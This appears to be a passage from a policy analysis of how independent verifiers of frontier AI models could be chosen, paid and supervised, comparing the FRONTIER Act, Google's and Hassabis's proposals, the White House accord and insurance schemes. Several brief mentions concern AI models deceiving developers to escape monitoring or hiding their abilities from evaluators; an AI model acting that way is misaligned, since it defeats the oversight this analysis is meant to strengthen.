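The bill has several defences against lenient IVOs. At least every six months, an IVO would have to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not press for changes to a finished report before the government saw it. The IVO would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to disclose any limits on that access. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

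The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. That could serve as a backcheck, but the bill doesn't require a different IVO to carry it out. The verification section also doesn't stop a developer from changing IVOs after a critical report, though the regulations could add a rule like the one for ships that change classification society.

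The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail to meet the standard, unless the IVO shows that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure came from the developer's refusal to act. This is close to the scheme Bova and colleagues recommend, because an IVO loses its income only when it misses something. The rule also gives IVOs a reason to list every conceivable weakness, and the government may then struggle to tell which warnings matter.

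On the other hand, the bill gives licensed IVOs immunity from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". Immunity may be necessary to get anyone to do the work, since a single claim could bankrupt a small verifier. But an IVO that had merely been careless would risk its licence and reputation without having to pay damages.

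A Fortune (2026) article supporting the bill points out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its planes are safe and drug companies don't approve their own trials. These are good arguments for outside checking but weaker ones for competing private verifiers, because in both cases a government agency makes the final decision. The article's third example, the auditing of company accounts, is much closer to what the bill proposes.

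The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in this area. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. SB 813 might survive because it imposes no obligations on developers.

### Proposals for one body

The plans for a single body all borrow from FINRA, but they differ on who would test the models. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, and the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it.

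Under Google's plan, professional audit firms would do the auditing, not the FARO. At first, each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire a firm to check every year that it had followed the framework. Auditors would test models against common technical standards only after the FARO had adopted some. Although one body would write the rules, developers would still choose and pay their auditors, so the plan could have the same problem with auditor shopping as a system with no FARO.

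Google also wants developers to be able to address an auditor's findings before the report is final, and wants the reports to go to the FARO confidentially. This would get some faults fixed quickly, but the FARO might never learn what the auditor first found, and outsiders could not compare different auditors' reports.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, would give a central body more of the work. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body that would design the tests and run them with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. Outside auditors would help, but developers could not choose a competing body.

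The body would write its first tests in consultation with the developers. Hassabis recognises the danger that developers will train models to do well on tests they have seen, and wants the body eventually to create its own secret ones. He also suggests that it could coordinate a slowdown in development if the risks became serious enough. Competing verifiers could hardly do that, because each would see only its own clients and none could bind the others.

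Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, according to a July 2026 Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal (2026). AI companies and Wall Street firms, which worry about cyberattacks, would set the safety standards together. President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, and the story left open what the regulator would test and who would pay for it.

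Thomas offers the most detailed design. Every developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ calculations would have to join the self-regulatory body. The body's own staff would inspect developers and test their models, including those used only internally, so developers would not choose an outside auditor. The government's supervisor would decide when to change the membership threshold, because members could otherwise use it to their own advantage.

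The supervisor would grow out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. It could ask the body for a rule on a particular subject by a set date, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. Thomas expects this threat to keep the body working, since the industry would rather draft its own rules.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Members would elect the industry governors instead of each having a seat, and a new independent governor would need majority support from both the independent and the industry governors. That rule is meant to produce people the industry respects, but it also lets the industry block a critic. Elections also offer less protection in a body with few members, since four firms out of six acting together could fill every industry seat under simple majority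 voting.

The most original part of the design is its funding, a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer could then threaten the body's budget, an advantage in an industry with so few large firms. Developers could still influence the body in other ways. Thomas wants them to lend staff to the committees that draft the rules, and those people would presumably go back to their employers.

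Thomas also argues that members will want the body to be strict with their rivals. That may be true of a rule that burdens one firm more than another. But if a strict test would delay everybody's next model, all the members have the same reason to want it relaxed. In the 1990s, dealers influenced NASD even though they competed with each other.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the Trump administration and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed to dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company will hire an external auditor and set up an internal safety team by 31 December. Minimum internal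 standards for its safety controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord has less supervision than any of the other schemes. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

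One of Desai's examples is an auditor that judges controls it helped to design. The accord's timetable makes this conflict more likely, because companies will hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, and some may ask them for advice. CMS spent eight years deciding what to do about the same conflict among hospital accreditors.

### Who chooses, pays and checks

The table compares the schemes on four of the five questions from the first section.

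| Scheme | Who writes the standard | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | Who checks the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Verifiers propose tests; the state identifies accepted standards | Developer | Usually the developer | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut's pilot | State sets goals; verifiers write criteria | Developer | Usually the developer | Department of Consumer Protection |
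| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department sets minimum rules; verifiers propose tests | Developer | Usually the developer | Commerce Department |
| Google's FARO | Each developer at first, later the FARO | Developer | Developer | The FARO |
| Hassabis's body | The body | No choice | Mostly the industry | Federal government |
| Bessent's reported plan | AI and finance industries together | No choice | Not reported | SEC |
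| Thomas's design | The body, with its supervisor's approval | No choice | Levy on computing suppliers | A new agency built from CAISI |
| White House accord | Each developer | Developer | Developer | Nobody outside the company |

The fifth question, whether failures become visible in time, is the hardest for all of them. Most models will never cause a catastrophe, even if poorly tested, so a careless verifier could have a clean record for years. The FRONTIER Act does the most to address this. It would require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours of learning of them, including the theft of a model or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Such incidents should be more common than catastrophes, and each would give the government a reason to recheck the verifier's last report.

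Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would publish redacted versions of their IVO's reports, so outside researchers could at least check the reasoning. Google's plan would keep audit reports confidential.

### Developers hiring their own referees

AI Frontiers' essay objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers, giving them a financial reason to be lenient. The objection applies to both state laws and the FRONTIER Act, and to the auditors in Google's plan and the accord. Evidence from New York's garages and CDO ratings supports it.

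The essay's alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer would have to pay claims for risks it underestimated, so it would have a reason to inspect developers carefully and charge reckless ones more, even though it could lose clients to cheaper rivals. Fire insurers played much the same role in the early years of UL.

LawAI, the institute's own blog, also argues that insurers can have better incentives than the people they insure. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant gets no reward for protecting the neighbours as well. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood benefits from that protection, so it has more reason to demand the improvement.

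However, AI insurers have little loss data to learn from, whereas fire insurers had thousands of fires. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that insurers are adding AI exclusions to their policies. It recommends a national database of AI incidents because insurers lack the data on the frequency and size of losses that they need to set prices.

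An insurer's potential losses are also limited. If it covers a developer for up to $1 billion, it has no more reason to prevent a $100 billion catastrophe than a $1 billion one. CSIS suggests a federal backstop for losses too large for the private market, but this would leave the government bearing the part of the risk that matters most. Insurance seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms. CSIS also recommends licensing IVOs, so it treats verification and insurance as complementary.

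Anthropic (2026) would keep private evaluators but give developers less control over them. In its policy framework, it warns of certificate shopping, which it calls "evaluator shopping". It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators. Random assignment and central payment were also part of the reform that reduced false passes in Gujarat.

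Anthropic's framework differs from Gujarat in two important ways. The auditors in Gujarat faced backchecks and eventually earned more for accurate readings, whereas Anthropic's example of a rating criterion is the rigour of an evaluator's public reasoning, and a well-argued report can still be wrong. The framework also presents ratings, random assignment and pooled funding as options, but firmly recommends only that a developer regularly engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the developer.

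The framework is stronger on publication. Evaluators would publish a review of each developer's risk report, including whether they disagreed with its conclusions, and would generally be free to publish other concerns as long as they protected confidential information. Anthropic has an interest in these rules because it would be subject to them, but a developer would not obviously ask for evaluators to be free to publish criticism. Anthropic also hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do the evaluators' job, and perhaps replace them.

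### Separating the standard from the test

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), compare an industry-funded AI body to credit rating agencies paid by bond issuers. They doubt that giving public governors a majority would be enough, because those governors can develop conflicts of interest over time.

Nguyen and colleagues propose splitting the work and funding each part differently. Only money from outside the industry should pay for the people who define "safe" and "tested". AI companies could pay for shared testing tools, which would make different evaluators' results comparable. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. For example, a research institute that has defence expertise, such as RAND, could work with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

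Shared tools are a good idea under any of the schemes, since two verifiers that run the same tests have less room to disagree, whether honestly or because it suits them. The rest of the plan is harder to carry out. Nguyen and colleagues don't say who would provide the non-industry money, and they accept that no institution has yet done such evaluations at scale. If only a few non-profits can do the work, developers lose most of their choice of evaluator, which may be an advantage.

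Access to models is a problem whether there is one verifier or several. Evaluators currently see a model only if its developer lets them, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement, so a developer can punish a critic by withholding the next model. Nguyen and colleagues want agreements that last several years and cover unreleased models. The FRONTIER Act gives licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) a legal right of access.

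The other problem is protecting developers' secrets. A body with early access to every developer's models would be a very valuable target for spies. Several verifiers would each have access to fewer models, but spies would have more places to break into.

They also warn that there is no settled science for measuring the dangers of frontier models. Because models change so quickly, they recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result. This is sensible, but process certification can miss defects in the product itself, as it did when TÜV Rheinland was checking PIP's processes while PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone.

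### Constitutional doubts about a private regulator

A single body with binding rules would face the same legal challenges as FINRA. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body's rules cannot take effect without government approval. Some courts have suggested that the government supervisor must also be able to edit them. Thomas therefore has the supervisor approve every rule and lets it enforce them directly alongside the body.

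These safeguards take time. FINRA's members can wait over a year for the SEC to approve a modest change, while Hassabis wants the tests for AI models updated every three months. A supervisor might approve a general rule once and let the body update the tests under it, but a developer whose model failed a new test could easily argue in court that the supervisor never approved that test. The D.C. Circuit has ruled that FINRA cannot expel Alpine before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. A court could likewise rule that a private body cannot keep a model off the market before its supervisor has had a chance to review that decision.

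The FRONTIER Act is less exposed because IVOs would report and refer, but would not write binding rules or punish anyone. The Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to suspend a model. A federal agency would avoid the problem altogether. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants one like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

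Thomas replies that an agency would be more open to political pressure. The president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, while in this design only the private board can dismiss its own members. This protects the board only partly, since the supervisor would still approve the rules and the budget.

A single body would also need an exemption from competition law, because its members would be rivals agreeing on how to release their products. Thomas suggests the president could start with a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organise private industry for national defence. After the European Commission investigated a similar arrangement among ship certifiers, their association, IACS, had to open up its membership and technical work.

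### Voluntary and compulsory checks

Fathom, which has promoted competing verifiers for two years, thinks verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It concedes that a competitive market "fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the mandatory one" (Fathom), though it still wants more IVOs for both.

This fits the evidence that competition worked better for insurers' ratings, which no regulation required, than for bond ratings, which had legal force. The FRONTIER Act would use competing verifiers for the risks that Fathom thinks are less suited to a market, so its success would depend heavily on how well the Under Secretary supervises them.

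Connecticut and California both let a company use its verification in court, so even a voluntary certificate can have legal value apart from its reputation among customers. A good lawyer for an injured person would attack a lax verifier's methods, and judges may learn which verifiers to trust. But if courts give every approved verifier's certificate the same weight, companies will have a reason to pick the most lenient of Connecticut's five verifiers. The university's evaluation could detect this only if the verifiers record the products they refuse as well as the ones they pass.

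## How many verifiers the frontier AI sector could support

Connecticut may approve up to five verifiers, and the FRONTIER Act sets no limit. In most industries a supervisor can let the market decide the number, because there are thousands of hospitals, ships or factories to check. Frontier AI has so few developers that a supervisor can list the likely clients by name, estimate the cost of checking each one, and work out how many verifiers the fees could support.

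### Who the clients would be

Developers in the FRONTIER Act's top tier would have to hire a licensed verifier, so they are the natural group to count. The tier's thresholds are 10²⁶ training calculations, $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Affiliates' revenue and spending count toward the two financial thresholds.

Epoch AI, a research group, names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta as the best-resourced developers. Google and Meta pass the financial tests many times over, and OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly pass them. xAI might not have passed the revenue test on its own, but it belongs to SpaceX and the bill counts affiliates' revenue, which brings the total to five.

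Other companies are less certain to qualify. Microsoft and Amazon have the money, but each would count only if it had trained its own model above 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia signed the White House accord and earns far more than $5 billion, but the bill's definition of AI spending doesn't mention chip design, Nvidia's main business. Chinese developers such as Alibaba could qualify if they do business in the United States, though they seem very unlikely to open their offices to an American verifier.

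Five to ten clients therefore seems reasonable. The calculations below mostly use six, which is also the number of companies that signed the accord.

### Strong models below the threshold

The 10²⁶ test may miss some of the models that most need checking. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, a commenter guesses that the largest Claude models used more.

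If that guess is right, Anthropic still belongs to the top tier, since one model above the threshold is enough. But the verifier's work covers only "frontier models", which the bill defines by the same threshold, so the verifier would not assess a Claude model below it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point about regulation. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家, describes his warning that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss strong models. That threshold had already left an incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

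EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller developers and help better-funded ones. Sacks puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOPs. His objection has some force for the bill's lowest tier, which has no financial test, but little for the top tier, where a small developer would still not meet the revenue and spending tests. Lowering the top tier's threshold would therefore cover more models but add hardly any clients for verifiers.

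Under the bill text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. That made sense when developers were expected to use ever more computing power. If better algorithms let them build equally dangerous models with less of it, only Congress could bring those models back within the rules.

### Who could do the checking

The best-known evaluator of frontier models is METR, a non-profit. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun to give a METR team the kind of access its own employees have. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that the team has six members. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Apollo Research does similar work to METR's and concentrates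 on whether models deceive the people who run them.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of AI evaluators, has twelve member organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that they are less separate than they look. The same people sit on several of their boards, and many of the organisations grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the risk of AI catastrophe. Groups with the same background may overlook the same dangers, in which case a second opinion adds little, though sharing donors doesn't give evaluators a reason to please an AI company.

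Large commercial firms could also enter the field. The defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi (*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026) that many existing evaluations measure only performance and not, for instance, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. A firm with long experience of testing business software may still have nobody who can judge whether a frontier model is hiding its abilities.

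New entrants also find it hard to prove themselves. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes a field with no accreditation, where a large company that needs an evaluator calls one of a few recognised names. Evaluators usually have to agree with each client on what counts as a safe result, so they start almost from scratch every time. Uncertainty about who is liable if an approved system later causes harm also discourages newcomers. The FRONTIER Act's immunity would remove that uncertainty for licensed verifiers, but it would leave victims somewhat worse off.

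People are the scarcest resource. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the skills verifiers need, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Many of those who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. An Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR told Axios that he joined after the investigation had ended.

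In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. The comparison is fair, but accounting has far more people who could step in than frontier AI does. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to review their staff for conflicts of interest. If the government read this strictly and excluded everyone who had recently worked at a developer, verifiers would be more independent, but there would be fewer of them.

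### What a verifier would cost

A verifier pays some costs for each client, such as the team that works inside the company and the computing power for its tests. It pays other costs regardless of how many clients it has, such as designing the tests, keeping secrets safe and running the organisation.

Thomas uses about $1 million a year as the benchmark pay for a good AI engineer. At that rate, a six-person team like METR's at Anthropic costs $6 million a year. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of computing credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). Five such investigations a year would cost $2 million in computing. The total is $8 million a year per client.

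Suppose a verifier also has fixed costs of $20 million a year, made up of $15 million for 15 more people at the same pay of $1 million each and $5 million for secure offices and equipment. All these inputs are illustrative. Non-profits probably pay less than $1 million per person, and nobody has run a licensed verifier for frontier AI.

Suppose there are N clients. Each pays a yearly fee F and costs the verifier v to check, and each verifier has fixed costs of C. If n verifiers share the clients equally, each has N/n clients and earns (N/n)(F − v) before paying its fixed costs. It breaks even if that amount is at least C, so the number of verifiers can be at most

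N(F − v) / C.

If six clients each pay a fee of $15 million, verifiers have $42 million left after the cost of serving each client, or $7 million per client. That covers the fixed costs of two verifiers. A fee of $30 million leaves $132 million, enough for six.

The table shows other cases, counting only whole clients. With ten clients and a fee of $20 million, for example, the formula gives six verifiers, but each needs two clients to survive, so there is room for only five.

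| Yearly fee per client | Clients each verifier needs | Verifiers with 4 clients in the market | With 6 clients | With 10 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $15 million | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $20 million | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| $30 million | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The six verifiers in the bottom row, with one client each, probably wouldn't last if developers cared about price. To cover its costs, a verifier with one client must charge at least $28 million, while one with two clients could charge $18 million, one with three about $14.7 million, and one with all six about $11.3 million. Each verifier would have a strong reason to undercut the others and take their clients, until only one or two were left. Price competition also leaves a single certifier in Strausz's model, but there the cause is reputation rather than fixed costs.

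### Money is not the main limit

A developer at the bottom of the top tier spends $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. A $30 million fee would be 0.9 per cent of its annual spending. Each additional verifier adds $20 million a year in fixed costs for the industry, so six would cost $168 million in total, compared with $68 million for one. The extra $100 million is a lot for a regulator but not for these companies. If money were the only constraint, the sector could support as many verifiers as it has developers.

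Talent is a tighter constraint. On the assumptions above, six clients need 36 people to check them, and each verifier needs 15 more. One verifier would employ 51 people, two would employ 66 between them, and six would employ 126. The additional people would design the same kinds of test in separate offices rather than examine more models, which is wasteful unless they produce different tests.

Higher fees wouldn't quickly produce more experts, because verifiers and developers recruit from the same small group. If competition for staff doubled an expert's pay to $2 million, the cost per client would rise to $14 million and the fixed costs to $35 million. At a fee of $30 million, the market would support two verifiers instead of six. Developers would pay for this through both the fees and higher salaries for their own engineers.

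The pool is even smaller for the most sensitive work. Thomas points out that foreign nationals can't get the security clearances needed to test models for dangerous cyber or biological abilities, and many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals.

Lawmakers could make the shortage worse by requiring more frequent evaluations. The FRONTIER Act requires a report on each top-tier developer at least every six months, or at least 12 a year for six developers. A Massachusetts bill would require evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months, or about 18 a year for the same six. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, told Irwin that continuous auditing is "a really intensive ask", though not an impossible one.

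The FRONTIER Act partly allows for a shortage, since the one-year period for hiring a verifier starts only when the government has licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement". But licensing a single verifier with room for one client would start the period for all six developers. It would make more sense to start it separately for each developer, or once licensed verifiers had room for all six.

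Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on another bill to address this. Jacobs told Irwin that the government would do some of the checking while private verifiers built capacity. That could help, as long as the government didn't have to hire the same people.

### A verifier with one client

A verifier can earn enough to survive and still not be independent. It can afford to refuse a client that threatens to leave only if its number of clients is greater than one divided by the chance that giving in would be exposed.

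With six developers, this leaves little room for competition. Two verifiers with three clients each could resist the threat only if more than a third of false passes came to light. Three verifiers with two clients each could resist it only if more than half did, and a verifier with one client couldn't resist it even if all of them did. So although a fee of $30 million could pay for six competing verifiers, this reasoning would support three at most, and only with good backchecks.

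The calculation leaves out some factors that could make a verifier less dependent on any one developer. A firm such as Accenture has many other clients, so losing one AI developer would hardly hurt it, while a scandal could hurt it a lot. But such a firm may also sell the developer consulting, or hope to, which gives the developer more leverage over it. A verifier could also find work with developers in the bill's second tier, which need only a yearly audit, or with the many businesses that use AI.

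The threat disappears if developers can't choose their verifiers, as in Gujarat's reformed pollution audits. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators, because outside assessments now depend on vendors that the companies select. If verifiers were assigned and centrally funded, their number would matter much less to their honesty, but it would still determine how many staff they needed.

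Refusing fees doesn't solve the problem either. METR has said it takes no funding from frontier labs, but OpenAI provided $400,000 of free credits for the investigation of its own agents. The investigators also relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. A verifier with a normal budget could buy its own credits, but relying on a closely related model is harder to avoid, because the best tools for studying frontier models are often other frontier models.

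The larger dependence is on access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted. But readers have to trust METR's judgement without seeing what it was based on, and METR needs Anthropic's goodwill to get access again.

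The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by giving licensed verifiers a legal right of access and letting the government see their unredacted reports. These protections would work equally well with one verifier or six. Verifiers could spend less on keeping information secret by working only on the developers' premises, but then the developers would control the working conditions.

### One reviewer for nuclear power

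The American nuclear industry has a single private reviewer, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The companies that ran reactors founded it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, and all of them belong to it. INPO inspects each plant with teams that include engineers on loan from other plants, and it reports its findings to the plant's management in confidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, has its own inspectors permanently at the plants and can shut a reactor down.

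INPO eases the shortage of experts by borrowing engineers from power companies, since the people best able to judge a reactor already work at one. Power companies can share engineers because they mostly sell electricity in different regions and lose little by showing each other their plants. AI developers, by contrast, sell similar products to the same customers. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models, but Curi reports that some people think this unlikely because the leading labs compete so fiercely. A single AI verifier would probably need its own permanent staff, so it couldn't reduce the number of experts needed as much as INPO does.

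Nuclear companies also have an unusual reason to want each other checked. An accident at one plant would turn the public against all of them, including those with perfect records. An AI catastrophe might do the same to AI developers, but a developer gains a great deal by releasing its model months before its rivals, and it may think that gain worth a small risk to the industry's reputation.

INPO doesn't show that one private reviewer is enough, because it has always worked alongside government inspectors. Bak-Coleman points out that the AI Evaluator Forum's proposal for evaluators inside AI companies borrows from the government's resident inspectors at nuclear plants. But a nuclear company can't send its resident inspector away, while METR's team is at Anthropic by invitation.

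### Four accounting firms

Large companies need an outside auditor for their accounts, and four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit nearly all of the biggest ones in the United States. There were five until Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had helped clients evade taxes, prosecutors agreed not to take the firm to trial if it paid a large penalty and accepted an outside monitor. Many observers thought the prosecutors did this partly because they feared leaving only three firms. OSHA had faced the same difficulty with UL, and CMS with the Joint Commission.

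Each of the big accounting firms has so many clients that it could lose almost any one of them without serious harm, but the authorities still found these firms hard to remove. AI verifiers would be just as hard to remove and more vulnerable to pressure from their clients.

If two verifiers had three clients each and one lost its licence, the other would need 18 more people at once to take on the three extra clients. It could find them quickly only by hiring the failed verifier's staff, so the same people might go on checking the same developers for a new employer. The FRONTIER Act would oblige the Under Secretary to revoke a licence in several circumstances, but that rule is hard to follow if it would leave half the industry without a verifier.

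A supervisor could prepare for this by penalising individuals. The bill requires a named official to sign each report and certify that it is accurate. If the regulations allowed it, the Under Secretary could bar that person from the work and leave the rest of the firm in business. That threat would be credible even with only two verifiers, but it wouldn't help if the whole firm had poor methods.

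### Lead verifiers and specialists

A small market could also divide the work among specialists. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier may subcontract parts of an assessment to organisations with special expertise. The lead verifier remains fully responsible for the report, and the subcontractors must meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. A biosecurity group could test whether every developer's models can help with biological weapons, without becoming a full verifier.

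This would save money and staff, because lead verifiers wouldn't each have to build every kind of test. Suppose that half of a verifier's $20 million in fixed costs pays for specialised tests, and that a shared group of specialists could develop those tests once for everybody for $10 million. At a fee of $15 million each, six clients would bring in $42 million more than the cost of serving them. Paying the specialists would leave $32 million, enough to support three lead verifiers with fixed costs of $10 million each, instead of two without sharing.

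Lead verifiers that share specialists would no longer be independent on the major dangers. If the only biological specialist's test misses a dangerous model, all three lead verifiers will pass it. The government could order a second assessment, but the second verifier might hire the same specialist and get the same answer. Licensing two specialists for each major danger would allow an independent check, though it would use up much of the saving.

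Certificate shopping could also occur among specialists, since a lead verifier that wants to keep a developer happy could choose the more lenient of two and still present the result as outside expertise. The bill requires applicants to name their proposed subcontractors in advance, so the government would at least know who they were. Letting the government choose the specialist for each assessment would be safer.

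### Measuring the market each year

The FRONTIER Act would require GAO, Congress's auditing agency, to report every year on the market for verifiers. GAO would report the number of licensed verifiers, their capacity to meet demand and anything that kept others from entering the market. It would also assess how independent the verifiers were from the AI industry and recommend changes.

GAO's report would probably reveal a shortage of verifiers, but the first one would come too early to show much else. It is due within a year of the law's passage, and the government has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Applicants would then have to submit their plans and win approval, so GAO might have only one or two new verifiers to describe, or none.

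GAO would also have to avoid treating a larger number of verifiers as an improvement, although the bill's reference to barriers to "a competitive and robust IVO market" suggests that more would be better. With six developers as clients, an increase from two verifiers to six could leave each verifier dependent on a single developer. It would be more useful to measure the share of each verifier's income that comes from its largest client, how often developers change verifiers, and whether they do so after a critical report. The bill already requires the Under Secretary to collect information on verifiers' funding, so GAO could obtain at least the first of these.

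Congress may be slow to act on GAO's findings. It took four years to act on GAO's recommendation about the Joint Commission, which would be a long time in AI. The reports would therefore be more useful if the Under Secretary could respond without a new law, for example by limiting how much of a verifier's income may come from one developer.
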